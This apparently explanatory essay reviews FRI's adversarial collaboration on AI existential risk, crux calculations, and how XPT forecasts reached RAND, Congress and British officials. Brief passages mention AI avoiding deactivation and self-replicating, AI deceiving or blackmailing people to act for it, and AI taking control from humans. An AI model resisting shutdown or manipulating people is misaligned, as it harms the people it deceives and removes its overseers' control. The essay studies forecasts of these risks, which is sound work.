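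The two groups still hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to the growing response to AI from governments and the public, not to the sceptics' arguments.

In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement. Stalemates are also common when scholars collaborate with their critics. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of such scholars in which about 34% said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had at least run new studies together, but forecasters cannot test predictions about 2100 by experiment.

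### How to calculate what a crux is worth

FRI asked the participants to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their views on the main question. Most of the cruxes had to resolve by 2030. A good crux has an uncertain answer that could change someone's view a lot. If someone is almost sure an event won't happen, it is not very useful as a crux, even if it would transform their view.

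FRI's measure, the value of information, combines the two:

value = c × D(u₁, u) + (1 − c) × D(u₀, u),

where c is the probability of the event, u is the forecaster's current estimate of catastrophe, and u₁ and u₀ are the estimates if the event does and doesn't happen. D measures the size of each change:

D(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will pass some test by 2030 at 50%. The forecaster would raise the estimate for catastrophe to 30% if AI passes and lower it to 10% if it fails. With base-10 logarithms, D is 0.0122 for a pass and 0.0159 for a failure, so the crux is worth their average, 0.0141. Knowing whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217. The crux therefore provides about 6.5% of that value, even though the forecaster's estimate would be three times as high after a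 pass as after a failure.

The answer to a crux can also leave a forecaster's estimate unchanged. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the published data and code for the study, a sceptic with the alias Eve puts the chance of catastrophe at 3%. Her estimate would still be 3% if AI-assisted cyberattacks became common and a cyberattack killed or injured at least 100 people.

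FRI used logarithms because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. It built a related measure of how much a crux would narrow the gap between two people. For example, one person might give catastrophe a 1% chance and another 40%, but both would say 90% if a certain event happened and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about how likely the event is, with one giving it a 1% chance and the other 44%. Once they know whether it has happened, they will agree almost completely.

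If two people give a crux event the same probability, learning whether it happened will not, on average, narrow the gap in percentage points between their forecasts, assuming the same person's forecast stays higher either way. This is because each person's possible future forecasts average out to their current one. The gap narrows, on average, when they disagree about how likely the event is but broadly agree about what it would mean.

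### The best cruxes

FRI and the participants came up with about 250 ideas. Participants forecast 33 of them, taking ten minutes on each, and spent about an hour on each of four questions. The best crux for narrowing the gap was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

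The calculation for one typical pair shows how little it would help:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave a 15% chance that METR would find the abilities, and Yael gave 31.5%. FRI combined these into 22.2%, which makes the expected gap about 21.7 points, one point smaller than before. Rosenberg and colleagues report a reduction of 1.2 points, or about 5%, apparently because they applied a percentage from their logarithmic measure to the gap in points. By either calculation, about 95% of the disagreement would remain. The expected narrowing comes from the case in which METR finds nothing and Yael becomes less worried. If METR did find the abilities, the two would be further apart.

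The groups had different cruxes. Apart from one economic question that resolves in 2070, the most valuable question for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. (Alignment researchers work on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend.) For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster's estimate would rise to at least 5%. Participants expected people they trusted to change their minds only for good reasons, and did not expect this of the other side, so they probably didn't mean that they would just copy their peers. Of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven said the result would make no difference to them.

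Some popular topics were poor cruxes. The median person in each group would not change their estimate if US economic growth averaged 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, or if the government required tests of AI systems before release. The economic question for 2070 was whether world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in a single year. The concerned group gave this a 43% chance and the sceptics 2%, but participants disagreed about what it would mean, with ten thinking it would make catastrophe more likely, eight less likely, and four seeing no effect. Some argued that an AI boom on this scale would show that people had kept control of the technology.

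One candidate crux was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving a famous open problem in mathematics, from a list that included the unsolved Millennium Prize Problems. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. In 2026 AI solved two of the Millennium problems, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. In 2023, the median concerned participant had estimated the risk of catastrophe at 20% if AI solved a listed problem and about 24% if it didn't, while the sceptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.10%. Based on these estimates, the breakthrough should barely affect either group's view of the danger.

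People may be poor judges of how events will change their forecasts. The concerned group expected new AI policies to barely change their estimates, yet some lowered those estimates during the study because policymakers had begun to pay attention. When the group spent an hour instead of ten minutes on a question about deadly AI accidents, their median estimate of catastrophe after such accidents fell from 37% to 17%. FRI also didn't ask what would happen if several cruxes turned out the same way, so the total effect of events by 2030 could be larger than the 5% from one question.

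FRI invited readers to find better cruxes. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study in 2025, and *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of information discovery, cites it.

### Agreement about the longer term

The groups agreed about more than their headline estimates suggest. The table gives their median forecasts, with the final estimates for existential catastrophe.

| Outcome | Sceptics | Concerned |
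|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several severe harms from AI by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| At least one of the severe harms in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The severe harms were extinction, a halving of the population, and people's average rating of their lives falling below 4 out of 10. The concerned group expected most of this risk to come before 2100. The sceptics gave a 12% chance of such a harm between 2100 and 2200, compared with the concerned group's 3%, and a 20% chance over the following eight centuries, compared with 1%.

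Timing explains only part of the disagreement. Karger said in his interview with Luisa Rodriguez that both groups were worried about AI but disagreed about when it would become dangerous. However, much of their agreement comes from including less extreme outcomes. The concerned group's estimate for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics', while its estimate for the longer list of harms by the same date was less than five times theirs. The sceptics' 30% for the next 1,000 years also covers the whole list, so it doesn't mean that they expect AI to cause extinction eventually.

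The groups also had very different expectations of what would happen after powerful AI was developed. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045. The median sceptic said 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics said never. Sceptics thought that important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that companies or governments might choose not to use the most powerful systems widely. They gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, compared with 4% for the concerned group. Concerned participants replied that an AI wouldn't need robots if it could pay, deceive or blackmail people into acting for it.

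### Different starting assumptions

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the groups disagreed about what counts as good evidence. Sceptics began with the historical record, in which most things change slowly and humanity has survived every danger so far. Concerned participants thought that record was a poor guide to something as new as smarter-than-human AI. When they did use history, they pointed to the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

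A concerned participant with the alias Teshi noticed that sceptics multiplied the probabilities of everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants multiplied the probabilities of everything that would have to go right for it to survive. If extinction requires five steps, each with a 30% chance, its probability is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If survival requires three things, each with a 90% chance, the probability of extinction is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The probabilities of the individual steps are invented and none is extreme, but the results are close to the two groups' real estimates.

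If different starting assumptions cause the disagreement, people should be able to understand each other's arguments and still not converge, as happened. The two sides should also differ about dangers other than AI, and in the XPT, people with high estimates for AI tended to have high estimates for nuclear and biological risks too. Finally, sceptics should respond more to demonstrations than to theory. Consistent with this, the median sceptic said that a positive finding from METR would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%.

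*Why They Disagree* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by studying arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. It found that optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts, their models of cause and effect, and their ideas about intelligence and control, and less in their moral values.

FRI's explanation that the concerned group put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments may reverse cause and effect. A reader who commented on *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to supply such an argument, while someone who expects continuity can point to the past. Another reader asked whether concerned people also trust long arguments on other subjects. If they do so only for AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they already hold. FRI has not yet tested whether their trust extends to other subjects,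 and lists this among its questions for future research.

Assumptions matter so much here because there is little evidence to override them. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the problem with a die. One side has a star, and three other sides might. The known facts support a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a star, but they don't rule out a chance as high as 4 in 6. Sceptics may have given something like the first kind of answer and concerned participants something like the second. Nobody has checked this, because FRI asked each participant for a single probability.

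### Who becomes an expert on AI risk

People who already think AI could destroy humanity have more reason to study the subject and to join a long tournament about it. If this explains the experts' high estimates, experts on other dangers should also be more worried than superforecasters, and experts outside the field of existential risk should be less worried than those inside it.

Both predictions fit the data reasonably well. In the XPT, the ratio between experts' and superforecasters' estimates was nearly as large for extinction from nuclear war as for extinction from AI, and superforecasters' ignorance of AI can't explain the nuclear result. LEAP, which recruited its experts much more broadly, found lower estimates of AI risk. Even assuming rapid progress, its median expert in 2026 put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, slightly below the 12% that the XPT's AI experts had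 given overall. Three years of fast progress in AI should, if anything, have raised estimates.

The LEAP comparison is imprecise because its experts include economists and policy specialists, who may know less about the dangers of AI. Studying a risk can also make a reasonable person more worried about it. FRI has no record of what the experts believed before they entered the field, so researchers can't tell how much of the experts' worry came from studying the risk and how much they already had.

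The adversarial collaboration can't help here, because FRI chose one group for being worried about AI and the other for not being worried. Motives may also play a part. A commenter on FRI's summary argued that AI safety researchers have more to lose from changing their minds, because if they are right, their work is among the most important in history. Superforecasters could raise their estimates from 0.1% to 2% and lose little personally. This is speculation, but it would help explain why the worried group might resist persuasion, though not why the superforecasters also barely changed their estimates.

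### What superforecasters knew about AI in 2022

The simplest explanation is that superforecasters hadn't followed AI closely. If so, they would underestimate its progress by more than experts did, and catch up as they learned more. Their forecasts of AI progress fit this explanation very well. Superforecasters gave lower chances than experts to all four AI results that the Forecasting Research Institute scored in 2025. They expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, five years later than experts did and ten years after it actually reached that level.

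Lack of knowledge about AI doesn't explain the disagreement about risk well. The sceptics in the collaboration had 80 hours to catch up by reading and consulting specialists, but their risk estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points. They already thought powerful AI had a 90% chance of arriving this century, so they weren't dismissing the technology as hype.

The two sides may still not have fully understood each other. One commenter noticed that when sceptics summarised the concerned participants' case, they left out the argument that survival would require many things to go right. Some participants on each side also complained that the other misunderstood them. FRI didn't test whether participants could reason from the other side's assumptions, which would be stronger evidence of understanding than being able to list its arguments.

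### The habit of predicting little change

Superforecasters earned their title on questions that usually closed within months, and for many such questions it is reasonable to predict little change. If they carried the habit of predicting little change over to AI, they should also predict less change than experts do when forecasting other subjects. They should also be more accurate than experts when change is slow and less accurate when a trend speeds up.

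Across FRI's studies, superforecasters' caution looks like a general tendency that happened to make their forecasts of AI benchmarks less accurate. In the XPT, they expected less progress than experts did in both AI and carbon capture, and were less accurate than experts on AI but more accurate on carbon capture. They also expected fewer novices to succeed at laboratory tasks than virologists did, and came closer to the actual numbers.

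On some questions, the sceptics expected more from AI than the concerned group did. They gave a higher chance to AI solving a famous mathematical problem, and a slightly higher chance, 70% against 65%, to AI reliably writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs by 2030. Superforecasters may have learned their general caution from tournaments, or tournaments may reward people who were already cautious. Comparing the same people's forecasts before and after years of tournaments would help to separate the two explanations. Under either one, a panel of superforecasters would lean towards predicting continuity.

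Forecasting from how often something has happened before almost automatically gives very low probabilities for human extinction, because it has never happened. These forecasts can't be scored in the same way as a forecast of carbon capture. Predicting no extinction has been correct every year so far, and that would be true even if extinction were about to happen.

### Small probabilities and weak incentives

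The XPT's experiment on the public showed that people are bad at expressing very small probabilities. If this caused the disagreement, estimates should vary widely within the sceptical group, and the two sides should agree much more about more likely outcomes.

The first prediction is correct. The sceptics' initial estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe ranged from 0.0000001% to 3%, a factor of 30 million. The lowest final estimate was 0.0001%, a thousand times the lowest initial one. With estimates this spread out, a few different answers near the middle of an 11-person group could greatly change ratios such as "170 times", so these ratios shouldn't be taken literally.

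The second prediction mostly fails. The sceptics gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity, and the concerned group gave 32%. Most people can tell those probabilities apart. The XPT estimates for an AI catastrophe, about 2% and 12%, are also too large for confusion about tiny numbers to explain the gap. The problem makes the disagreement about extinction look more precise than it is, but doesn't cause it.

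The effect of weak incentives is harder to assess. Nobody will win a prize for an accurate forecast about 2100, so participants could express loyalty to their side, or think less hard, without losing a prize. If this caused the disagreement, the groups should have agreed more on questions with money at stake, and the XPT groups did agree on many near-term questions. But those questions also had more evidence behind them, which could explain the agreement instead. The sceptics' 80 hours of work are also evidence against a lack of effort, although FRI paid by the hour.

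Weak incentives alone can't explain why experts gave high estimates and superforecasters low ones. Each group would also need a reason to lean in its own direction, such as a tendency to look for confirming evidence, which Karger and colleagues suggest. FRI could test the effect of incentives by paying randomly chosen forecasters to predict other skilled forecasters' answers (reciprocal scoring) and paying the rest a flat fee. *Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends reciprocal scoring for long-range questions, but says the gains in information might be modest and limited to a horizon of one to five years.

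### Why forecasts of AI progress converged

Most of the convergence between superforecasters and experts on AGI seems to have come from the superforecasters. Between the XPT in 2022 and LEAP's survey of spring 2026, the superforecasters' implied chance of AGI by 2050 roughly doubled, while the experts' fell only from 46% to about 40%. The comparison is rough because the questions defined AGI differently and only five AI experts answered in 2022.

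Some of the change comes from who took part. LEAP includes economists and think-tank researchers, and gives less weight to people with ties to effective altruism, so its experts may expect slower progress than the XPT's did. The superforecasters also changed, and those who join a three-year panel on AI are probably more interested in the subject than those who joined a tournament that also covered nuclear war and climate change.

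LEAP also asks different questions from the XPT. Most are about the next few years, on which superforecasters and experts had often agreed even in 2022. Putting the same background data beside each question for everyone also removes one of the experts' advantages, since XPT participants who didn't know the latest benchmark score had to find it themselves.

But superforecasters also learned from events. Among people who answered LEAP's question about AI's effect on society in both 2025 and 2026, superforecasters raised their answers about twice as much as experts did. Changes in the panel or the question can't explain this. Superforecasters had underestimated progress by more, so they had further to move, and frequent revision is part of what made them accurate in tournaments.

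Learning would explain why superforecasters caught up with the experts, but not why they went on to give earlier dates. In 2026, their median dates for AGI and for eight-hour software tasks were two or three years earlier than the experts'. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty, since the middle half of the median expert's forecast for AGI covered 26 years. The superforecasters also spent about twice as long on LEAP's early surveys as the experts did, and may have paid more attention to recent results. They also gave an earlier date on the ForecastBench question, which was about forecasting, their own speciality.

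### The disagreement about risk

People can agree about how AI will progress and still disagree about how dangerous it will be. The XPT's groups still disagreed about extinction when FRI asked them to assume AGI by 2070. The collaboration's groups disagreed even more, though they gave almost the same probability of powerful AI by 2100.

The disagreement grows with the size of the disaster. In LEAP's 2026 survey, superforecasters gave a slightly higher chance than experts that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The sceptics in the collaboration also gave a higher chance than the concerned group, 4% compared with 2%, that misuse of AI would make people's lives much worse by 2100. The two groups disagreed mainly about outcomes in which most people die, especially those that people had not intended. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that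 AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%.

Many sceptics found even their own estimates alarming. One wrote that governments should respond to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as they would to a 25% chance. An official who accepts that view can act without knowing which group is right, at least on measures that a 1% chance would justify.

Future events may not bring the groups much closer on the risk itself. FRI asked them to imagine that by 2030 AI had caused a disaster with at least 10,000 deaths or $1 billion in damage, followed within three years by a second with at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The median sceptic would then put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 1.3%, and the median concerned participant at 17%.

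## How the forecasts reached legislators and agencies

The clearest official use of the 2022 tournament (XPT) is in RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a 2024 report that US agencies requested to meet a requirement set by Congress. The report includes eight of the tournament's figures on nuclear war and probably one on AI, but its recommendations do not depend on any of them. The British government's main papers for the 2023 AI Safety Summit did not cite the tournament. A web search found no testimony to Congress that names the tournament.

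### The assessment that Congress required

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of threats to human civilisation over the next 30 years. The threats are AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The act also requires officials to plan how they would protect civilians in a catastrophe and to test the plan in a national exercise.

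The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA turned to a research centre that RAND, a non-profit research organisation, runs for the department. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed unclassified research on each threat, including the XPT's published results. The government had not commissioned those forecasts, and the centre did not run a forecasting panel for the report. A notice at the front says the findings do not necessarily reflect the department's opinion or policy, so the report's figures should not be read as the department's own estimates.

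RAND used a broader idea of catastrophe than the XPT, which counted only deaths. RAND also considered damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. An event with relatively few deaths could count if it brought civil society to a halt. Even perfectly accurate XPT forecasts would therefore have answered only part of RAND's question.

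### Eight figures on nuclear war

In the chapter on nuclear war, the authors list estimates from several sources, including these medians from the XPT:

| Nuclear risk | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 1% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.83% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 8% | 4% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.55% | 0.074% |

This is a fair way to present the results because readers can see that the groups disagreed and by how much. However, the text does not discuss why the groups differed or which deserves more trust. It also omits the XPT's definition of a catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

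The definition matters because the list mixes different outcomes. Its highest figure, 54% by 2100, comes from the mathematician Martin Hellman and is the chance of a large-scale nuclear war, whatever the death toll. Hellman estimated the risk at about 1% a year. If that stays constant for 77 years, the chance of at least one war is 1 − 0.99⁷⁷, or 54%. His range of 0.3% to 3% a year gives 21% to 90% by 2100. Someone could accept both the 54% and the superforecasters' 4% by believing that most nuclear wars would kill less than a tenth of humanity.

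The list also makes the tournament's figures look more exact than they are. It has a "~" before Hellman's numbers to mark them as approximate, but none before the superforecasters' 0.074%, even though the XPT's own survey of the public had shown how unstable such small probabilities can be. At least one entry seems to be a mistake. The list gives the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war as 0.01%, but he puts it at about 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%, in *The Precipice*.

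Willis and colleagues concluded from the list that experts generally think nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction. They also cited a calculation by the physicist Bernard Feld, who estimated in 1976 that the fallout from one very large bomb exploding at ground level would be lethal over about 1,000 square miles. It would take about 60,000 such bombs to cover all the land on Earth. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the late 1980s, but most were far smaller than the bomb in Feld's calculation. Officials can therefore compare the low forecasts of extinction from nuclear war with what is known about the weapons, but they cannot make a similar comparison for AI.

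### A 5% estimate without a source

Willis and colleagues treat the forecasts less carefully in the AI chapter. In a paragraph on surveys, they report that 80 participants in "another study", 32 of them with expertise in AI, estimated a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050, but they do not name or cite the study.

The study was probably the XPT. Many of the 80 had studied existential risk, as the XPT's experts had, and the number matches if the tournament had 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The XPT report also appears in RAND's full reference list, but not in the AI chapter's own list of works, so a FEMA planner could not trace the 5% from the chapter.

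If RAND's 5% figure for 2050 comes from the XPT, RAND gave the experts' answer and left out the superforecasters'. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives the superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe as 0.01% by 2030 and 2.13% by 2100. Their figure for 2050 should lie between those two, because any catastrophe before 2050 also happens before 2100. It would therefore be less than half of RAND's figure, and possibly much less.

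The omission affects how AI compares with the other threats. In the experts' figures from RAND's two chapters, AI (5% by 2050) looks more dangerous than nuclear war (3.4%). The superforecasters ranked nuclear war above AI for 2100. RAND does not compare the two figures, but an official deciding which threat to plan for first might well do so.

The same paragraph cites three surveys of AI researchers. In 2016 and 2022, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI's long-run effect on humanity would be "extremely bad", for example by causing extinction. In a similar survey in 2019, the median was 2%. The unnamed study also reported 5%, but its question covered only the years to 2050, while the researchers' surveys had no end date. Someone who gives a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2050 would presumably give a higher one with no end date, so the similar figures probably don't reflect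 broad agreement. The XPT's AI experts gave a 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100.

Willis and colleagues described all four results as the opinions of AI researchers, which is wrong for the fourth because only 32 of its 80 participants had expertise in AI.

### RAND's own view of AI risk

The authors did not adopt the 5% figure, writing that there was "simply inadequate evidence" that AI would lead to global catastrophe within the 30 years they studied. They found no compelling evidence that AI could take control from humans in that time, and called the likelihood over 100 years unknowable.

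They mainly saw AI as making other dangers worse, "like pouring gas on a fire". For example, a faulty AI system might give a president a false warning of incoming enemy missiles, or AI might help someone design a new pathogen. It is hard to give AI a separate probability when it contributes to other risks in this way, as members of FRI's later expert panel found when they tried to divide the total risk between AI and other causes.

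RAND's conclusion sounds closer to the superforecasters' view than to the experts', but it is hard to say how close, because "no compelling evidence" could describe a risk of one in a million or one in 50. Karger complained of the same vagueness in congressional hearings.

### Why the authors avoided probabilities

Willis and colleagues did not build the assessment around probabilities. They argued that there is too little evidence to estimate many of these risks, because AI is new and some other threats are poorly understood. Researchers can sometimes fill such gaps by systematically collecting expert judgments, as FRI does, but Willis and colleagues thought this would probably not be enough for very new risks. They expected to have low confidence in estimates from any source "for the foreseeable future".

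They also objected to using probabilities to compare the six threats. The estimate for supervolcanoes comes from the geological record, while any estimate for AI comes mostly from opinion, and putting the two numbers side by side would hide that difference. Instead, they described how each threat could lead to catastrophe and where people could intervene. This helps officials decide what to do because it separates the steps scientists understand from those they do not.

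Estimates of the risk from supervolcanoes have more evidence behind them than forecasts of AI catastrophe. A supereruption has an estimated 0.0067% chance of happening each year, or about 0.5% by 2100. In the XPT, the superforecasters gave only a 0.05% chance of a catastrophe from all non-human causes by 2100. The two figures are compatible if at most about one supereruption in ten would kill a tenth of humanity. Geologists and climate scientists can investigate whether that is reasonable, but nobody can check a forecast of AI catastrophe in this way because there is no record of past cases.

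FRI's results partly support RAND's caution. The XPT's forecasters underestimated AI progress within three years, and their accuracy on near-term questions had almost no relationship to their estimates of long-term risk. But officials still face this uncertainty when an assessment leaves out the numbers. They have to decide how much to spend on each threat, and any decision implies a rough view of how likely the threat is. Without estimates in the assessment, each reader will rely on their own.

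The section on preparing for disasters lists ways to help people recover from nuclear war, such as stockpiling food and medical supplies. For AI, it describes recovery measures as "not applicable" because nobody knows what form a catastrophe would take. Yet a 5% chance of an event that kills at least 800 million people means at least 40 million expected deaths. If AI mostly makes wars and pandemics worse, as the authors argue, the same stockpiles would also help after a disaster that AI had contributed to. Either the authors gave the 5% chance very little weight, or they did not follow through on its implications.

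RAND researchers have since run their own expert study on AI risk, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026). They asked 24 US experts which legal and policy measures were most likely to reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. FRI did something similar in its study of biological risk. Judging which measures would help may be easier than estimating the total risk.

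### Congress

*Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI* gives an example of how legislators talked about AI in July 2023, the month FRI released its full report on the XPT. A senator said the word he kept hearing from the public about AI was "scary", and then credited the witnesses with "objective, fact-based views" of the dangers, potentially including human extinction. Forecasts from people outside the AI companies would have been relevant to a hearing like this, but the report was too new for its absence to mean much.

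Web searches found no later testimony that names the XPT and no record of FRI briefing Congress. This is weak evidence, because staff briefings are often private and citations can be hard to find even in public documents. RAND's eight figures, for example, appear in a single table in a report of more than 200 pages. A web search could easily miss a similar reference in a study by the Congressional Research Service, the Government Accountability Office or the White House's economists. The best-documented contact with Congress is a seminar at the Congressional Budget Office on FRI's 2026 economics study.

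Some legislators are asking questions that FRI's work could help with. In January 2026, Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu discussed advanced AI with specialists from RAND, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and other organisations. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), they considered which warning signs might show that AI was becoming more general and autonomous. They also looked for "no-regrets" actions, which would be worth taking however AI develops.

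Participants in FRI's 2023 adversarial collaboration looked for warning signs, but the best one they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between their estimates of AI risk. Legislators can still use warning signs to decide when to act, but a warning sign is unlikely to settle the argument about how dangerous AI is.

Forecasts matter less for no-regrets actions than for most policies. If a measure is cheap and useful for other reasons, such as better protection against cyberattacks, it does not matter much whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% or 12%. Forecasts matter more for expensive measures, such as delaying the release of new models, which might be worthwhile if the chance is 12% but not if it is 2%.

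### The British summit papers

In October 2023, three months after the XPT report, the British government published a discussion paper for its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The paper covered the most advanced AI systems, and an accompanying paper, Annex A, covered future risks. Both cite surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, and Annex A also cites the forecasting site Metaculus. Neither lists the XPT in its references.

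The simplest explanation is timing, since officials may have done much of their research before July. They may also have preferred the AI Impacts surveys because those covered hundreds of AI researchers, while the XPT had only 32 AI experts and recruited partly through the effective altruism movement. There is no public evidence that officials considered the XPT and rejected it.

In Annex A, the British government cited Metaculus, an online crowd. The citation casts doubt on one of FRI's reasons for recruiting experts, its chief executive's argument that a government report cannot easily cite an online crowd. An agency may care more about whether a forecast is easy to find, up to date and on the right question than about who made it.

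Annex A presented five scenarios for AI in 2030 as possibilities to plan for, not as predictions. FRI later combined its own scenarios for 2030 with forecasts. Scenarios alone can help a department prepare for surprises without having to judge which is most likely, but they are not enough for deciding how to divide a limited budget between them.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments now also have a regular international review of the evidence on AI risk, the International AI Safety Report. The UK government commissioned it, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, by the report's Office of the Chair. More than 100 independent experts wrote the 2026 edition, with staff support from the UK's AI Security Institute. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the report's advisory panel.

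Officials in many countries can see a forecast cited in this report, but as evidence rather than advice. Bengio (2026), who chairs the project, notes that neither the report nor its advisory panel endorses any particular policy. The panel gives only technical feedback, so a citation would not mean that any of the governments involved had accepted the forecast.

### How much the forecasts counted

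An agency can commission a forecast, rely on one when it makes a decision, cite it as one view among several, or merely list it in the references. By that standard, the official documents on catastrophic risk made modest use of the XPT:

| Document | XPT figures | Both groups shown? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's chapter on nuclear war | Eight | Yes | One view among several |
| RAND's chapter on AI | Probably one, without a source | No | One view among several |
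| British discussion paper | None | – | Not cited |
| British Annex A | None | – | Not cited |

None of these documents contains a forecast that a government commissioned from FRI, or a recommendation that rests on one. RAND did, however, make substantive use of the XPT, drawing a conclusion about nuclear extinction from a list in which at least half the figures came from the tournament. For AI, RAND used the survey results only to show what people in the field believed, and concluded that more research was needed.

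Citations are an imperfect measure of influence. An official may change their mind after reading a forecast and never mention it in writing. FRI's chief executive has claimed that its work on biological risk had unpublished influence of this kind. Authors also sometimes add a forecast to a report after reaching their conclusions by other means. RAND's AI chapter may be an example, since its recommendations would be the same without the 5% figure.

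Officials could also come across the XPT in newspapers and on policy websites. *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, on the digital policy site Digital Watch, quoted *The Economist*'s summary of the results and gave the superforecasters' and AI experts' figures for both catastrophe and extinction. That short article contains more information about the disagreement over AI than RAND's AI chapter does.

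### A check on company claims

The main argument for giving officials these forecasts is that officials otherwise depend heavily on AI companies for predictions about AI. Willis and colleagues warned that a company's financial incentives may not favour safe and trustworthy systems. The same incentives may lead a chief executive to exaggerate how soon powerful AI will arrive in order to attract investors, or to play down its dangers to avoid regulation.

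Outside forecasts give officials a reason to press companies for details. An agency that heard a company warn of imminent superintelligence in late 2025 could have learned from Murphy and colleagues that most experts on LEAP, FRI's panel, disagreed. It could then have asked the company what it knew that the experts did not.

Todd's review found the company leaders' predictions closer to the truth than the panel's, though, so the panel would have been a poor substitute for them. Because progress mostly fell between the two forecasts, an official who treated the leaders' dates as the early end of a range and the panel's as the late end would have done much better than one who relied on the panel alone.

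Outside forecasters can't check a claim that depends on secret information. If a company tells a legislator that its unreleased model can do something dangerous, a panel can estimate how plausible that is, but only a test of the model can show whether it's true. Governments therefore need access to the models as well as independent forecasts.

### What a quoted median hides

The main argument against quoting these forecasts is that a single number doesn't show how much the forecasters disagreed or how weak the evidence is. RAND's 5% shows neither. It comes from one group of participants, though the study, if it was the XPT, was largely about how two groups differed. The figure also has no range, so a reader cannot tell whether most participants said something close to 5% or half said 0.5% and half said 20%.

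A policy's apparent benefit can depend greatly on which group's forecast is quoted. Suppose a measure would prevent a tenth of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and that such a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people. The measure would prevent at least 9.6 million expected deaths if the risk is 12%, as the XPT experts forecast, and at least 1.7 million if it is 2.13%, as the superforecasters forecast.

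For some decisions, it hardly matters which XPT forecasts an official trusts. The superforecasters put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01%, but that still means at least 80,000 expected deaths worldwide. An inexpensive safeguard that removed a tenth of the risk would prevent at least 8,000 of those expected deaths. Even an official who trusted the most reassuring forecasts could therefore support it, provided that such a small probability is meaningful.

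People also tend to drop qualifications when they repeat numbers, as happened with LEAP's "23% chance" of rapid AI progress. RAND's 5% already appears without its source or the other group's answer. If a later government report cites RAND for the figure, readers may mistake it for an official US estimate.

One response is to describe the disagreement in words. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) sets out three views of where AI is heading and discusses why their supporters disagree. This avoids false precision and shows officials which assumptions each view requires. But officials who read only such a description may assume that the three views are equally common or equally well supported. FRI's surveys can correct that by showing how many respondents hold each view.

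The two methods work well together. If its source was the XPT, RAND could have written that in 2022 a group of experts, many of whom studied existential risk, gave a 5% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, while skilled generalist forecasters gave about 2% even by 2100. It could have added that months of discussion had not brought the two groups to agreement. That version would have been only slightly longer and would have given planners reason not to treat 5% as the answer.
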